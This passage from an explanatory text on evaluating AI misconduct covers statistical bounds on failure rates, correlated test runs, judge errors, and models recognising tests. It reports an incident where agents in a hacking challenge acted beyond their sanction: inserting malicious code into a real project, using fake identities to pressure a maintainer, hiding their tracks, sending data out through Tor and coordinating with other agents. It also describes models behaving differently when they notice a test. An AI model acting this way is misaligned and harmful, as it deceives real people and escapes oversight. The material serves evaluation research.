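For 720 conversations the bound is 0.42%, or roughly 3 divided by 720.

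The GPT-4.1 Assistant trained on 100 sabotage stories had no failures with polite users but failed in 16% of conversations with rude users. The results are consistent because the bound from the polite test applies only to similar conversations, and nobody in that test insulted the Assistant.

A random sample of real conversations might not reveal the problem either. If 1% of users were rude, the overall failure rate would be 0.16%, and a random sample of 720 conversations would have about a 32% chance of containing no failures. A million conversations would still include about 1,600 failures. A tester who insulted the Assistant in 20 independent conversations would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure.

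Finding a circumstance that triggers unwanted behaviour helps far more than adding conversations of the same kind. Abstractive red-teaming, a method Anthropic described in March 2026, searches for categories of user requests that reliably make a model act against its intended character. One such category could be "requests from someone who has just insulted the model".

The figure of 0.42% also assumes that the conversations are independent, but 60 runs of each of 12 scenarios are not independent. If the Assistant gives safe advice about a circuit breaker once, it will probably do so again when the auditor asks about the same breaker. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that results were consistent for scenarios that tended to produce the behaviour and for those that tended not to. Only the scenarios in between varied much.

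The earlier formula for the effective number of independent accounts also applies to conversations. Only runs of the same scenario are correlated, so the formula's denominator uses the 60 runs per scenario instead of all 720. The approximate results are:

| Correlation within a scenario | Effective number | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 104 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 12% |
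| 1 | 12 | 22% |

In the last row, each scenario either always produces a failure or never does, so running it 60 times reveals no more than running it once. If no run fails, the tester can't estimate the correlation, because the results don't vary. Running 720 different scenarios once each would be safer, but they still wouldn't be a random sample of what users ask, since a model would have invented them all from one description.

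Random mistakes by the judge matter less than consistent ones. If the judge missed one failure in five at random, the upper bound on the failure rate for 720 independent conversations would rise from 0.42% to 0.52%. But if the judge never recognised a certain kind of misconduct, a clean result would put no limit on how often it occurs.

### Unsanctioned acts in 122 agent runs

A test designed for another purpose can also uncover misconduct that nobody listed. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes what happened in the 122 runs:

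| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned acts | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

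AISI learned of this from a security alert about data leaving its systems through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. It searched all 122 runs only after the alert, using automated scans and expert readers. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. That training probably discouraged fraud in general, but AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way.

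The explanation is similar to the one for the pharmacy robbery. AISI concluded that the agent did these things to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. In others, it broke the rules even though it had the information needed for the intended solution.

Mythos 5 acted without permission in 21% of its runs, but that rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The conditions were unusually permissive, and most of the acts were part of one agent's sustained effort. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found them and reused its accounts.

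The lack of failures in the other five models is also weak evidence, because each had only about nine runs. Nine independent runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), many capable models can recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The first version of Petri gave models many clues that they were being tested. Its simulated users wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real people did and asked almost six times as many questions per message. Some messages had dates from 2024, which a model trained on later text could recognise as out of date.

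Anthropic tried two remedies. It added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite anything implausible before the tested model sees it. It also gave the scenarios more background detail and made temptations less obvious. Together, the remedies reduced Claude models' awareness of the test by a median of 47.3%.

This figure covers only the awareness that models put into words. Anthropic expected unspoken awareness to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how far. For most models, misconduct remained about as common as before. Perhaps awareness had not been reducing misconduct much, or perhaps too much unspoken awareness remained. Several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, apparently because the temptations were now harder to notice. A more realistic test can therefore make a model look better for a reason unrelated to its conduct.

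Finding no unwanted behaviour is weaker evidence if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 720 independent tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 72 tests are informative, so the upper bound on its rate of unwanted behaviour rises from 0.42% to 4.1%. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no upper bound.

The real loss could be larger, because models probably don't recognise tests at random. Anthropic notes that some of the clues are also part of the temptation, such as giving a model unusual authority or access to secrets. The model may therefore be most likely to recognise a test in the conversations most likely to produce misconduct.

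Recognising a test can distort bad results too, if a model treats the test as a story and acts as the plot seems to require. In Petri's 2025 trials, Anthropic gave models documents about wrongdoing at a fictional company, and some models tried to report it to outsiders. To find out whether they were playing a role, the researchers replaced the wrongdoing with something harmless. In one scenario, the company dumps clean water into the ocean, and the documents call this safe but also mention keeping it "under wraps". Models still sometimes tried to report the company, although less often. They may have been responding to the secrecy, which in stories usually means that somebody has done something wrong.

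The same doubt applies to the 122 agent runs. AISI can't yet determine when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional test.

One remedy is to make the test more like real use. Anthropic released a third version of Petri in May 2026 with an add-on called Dish, which tests a model with the same instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. This should remove many of the clues that the test is artificial, but the auditor still has to invent a situation that tempts the model to misbehave.
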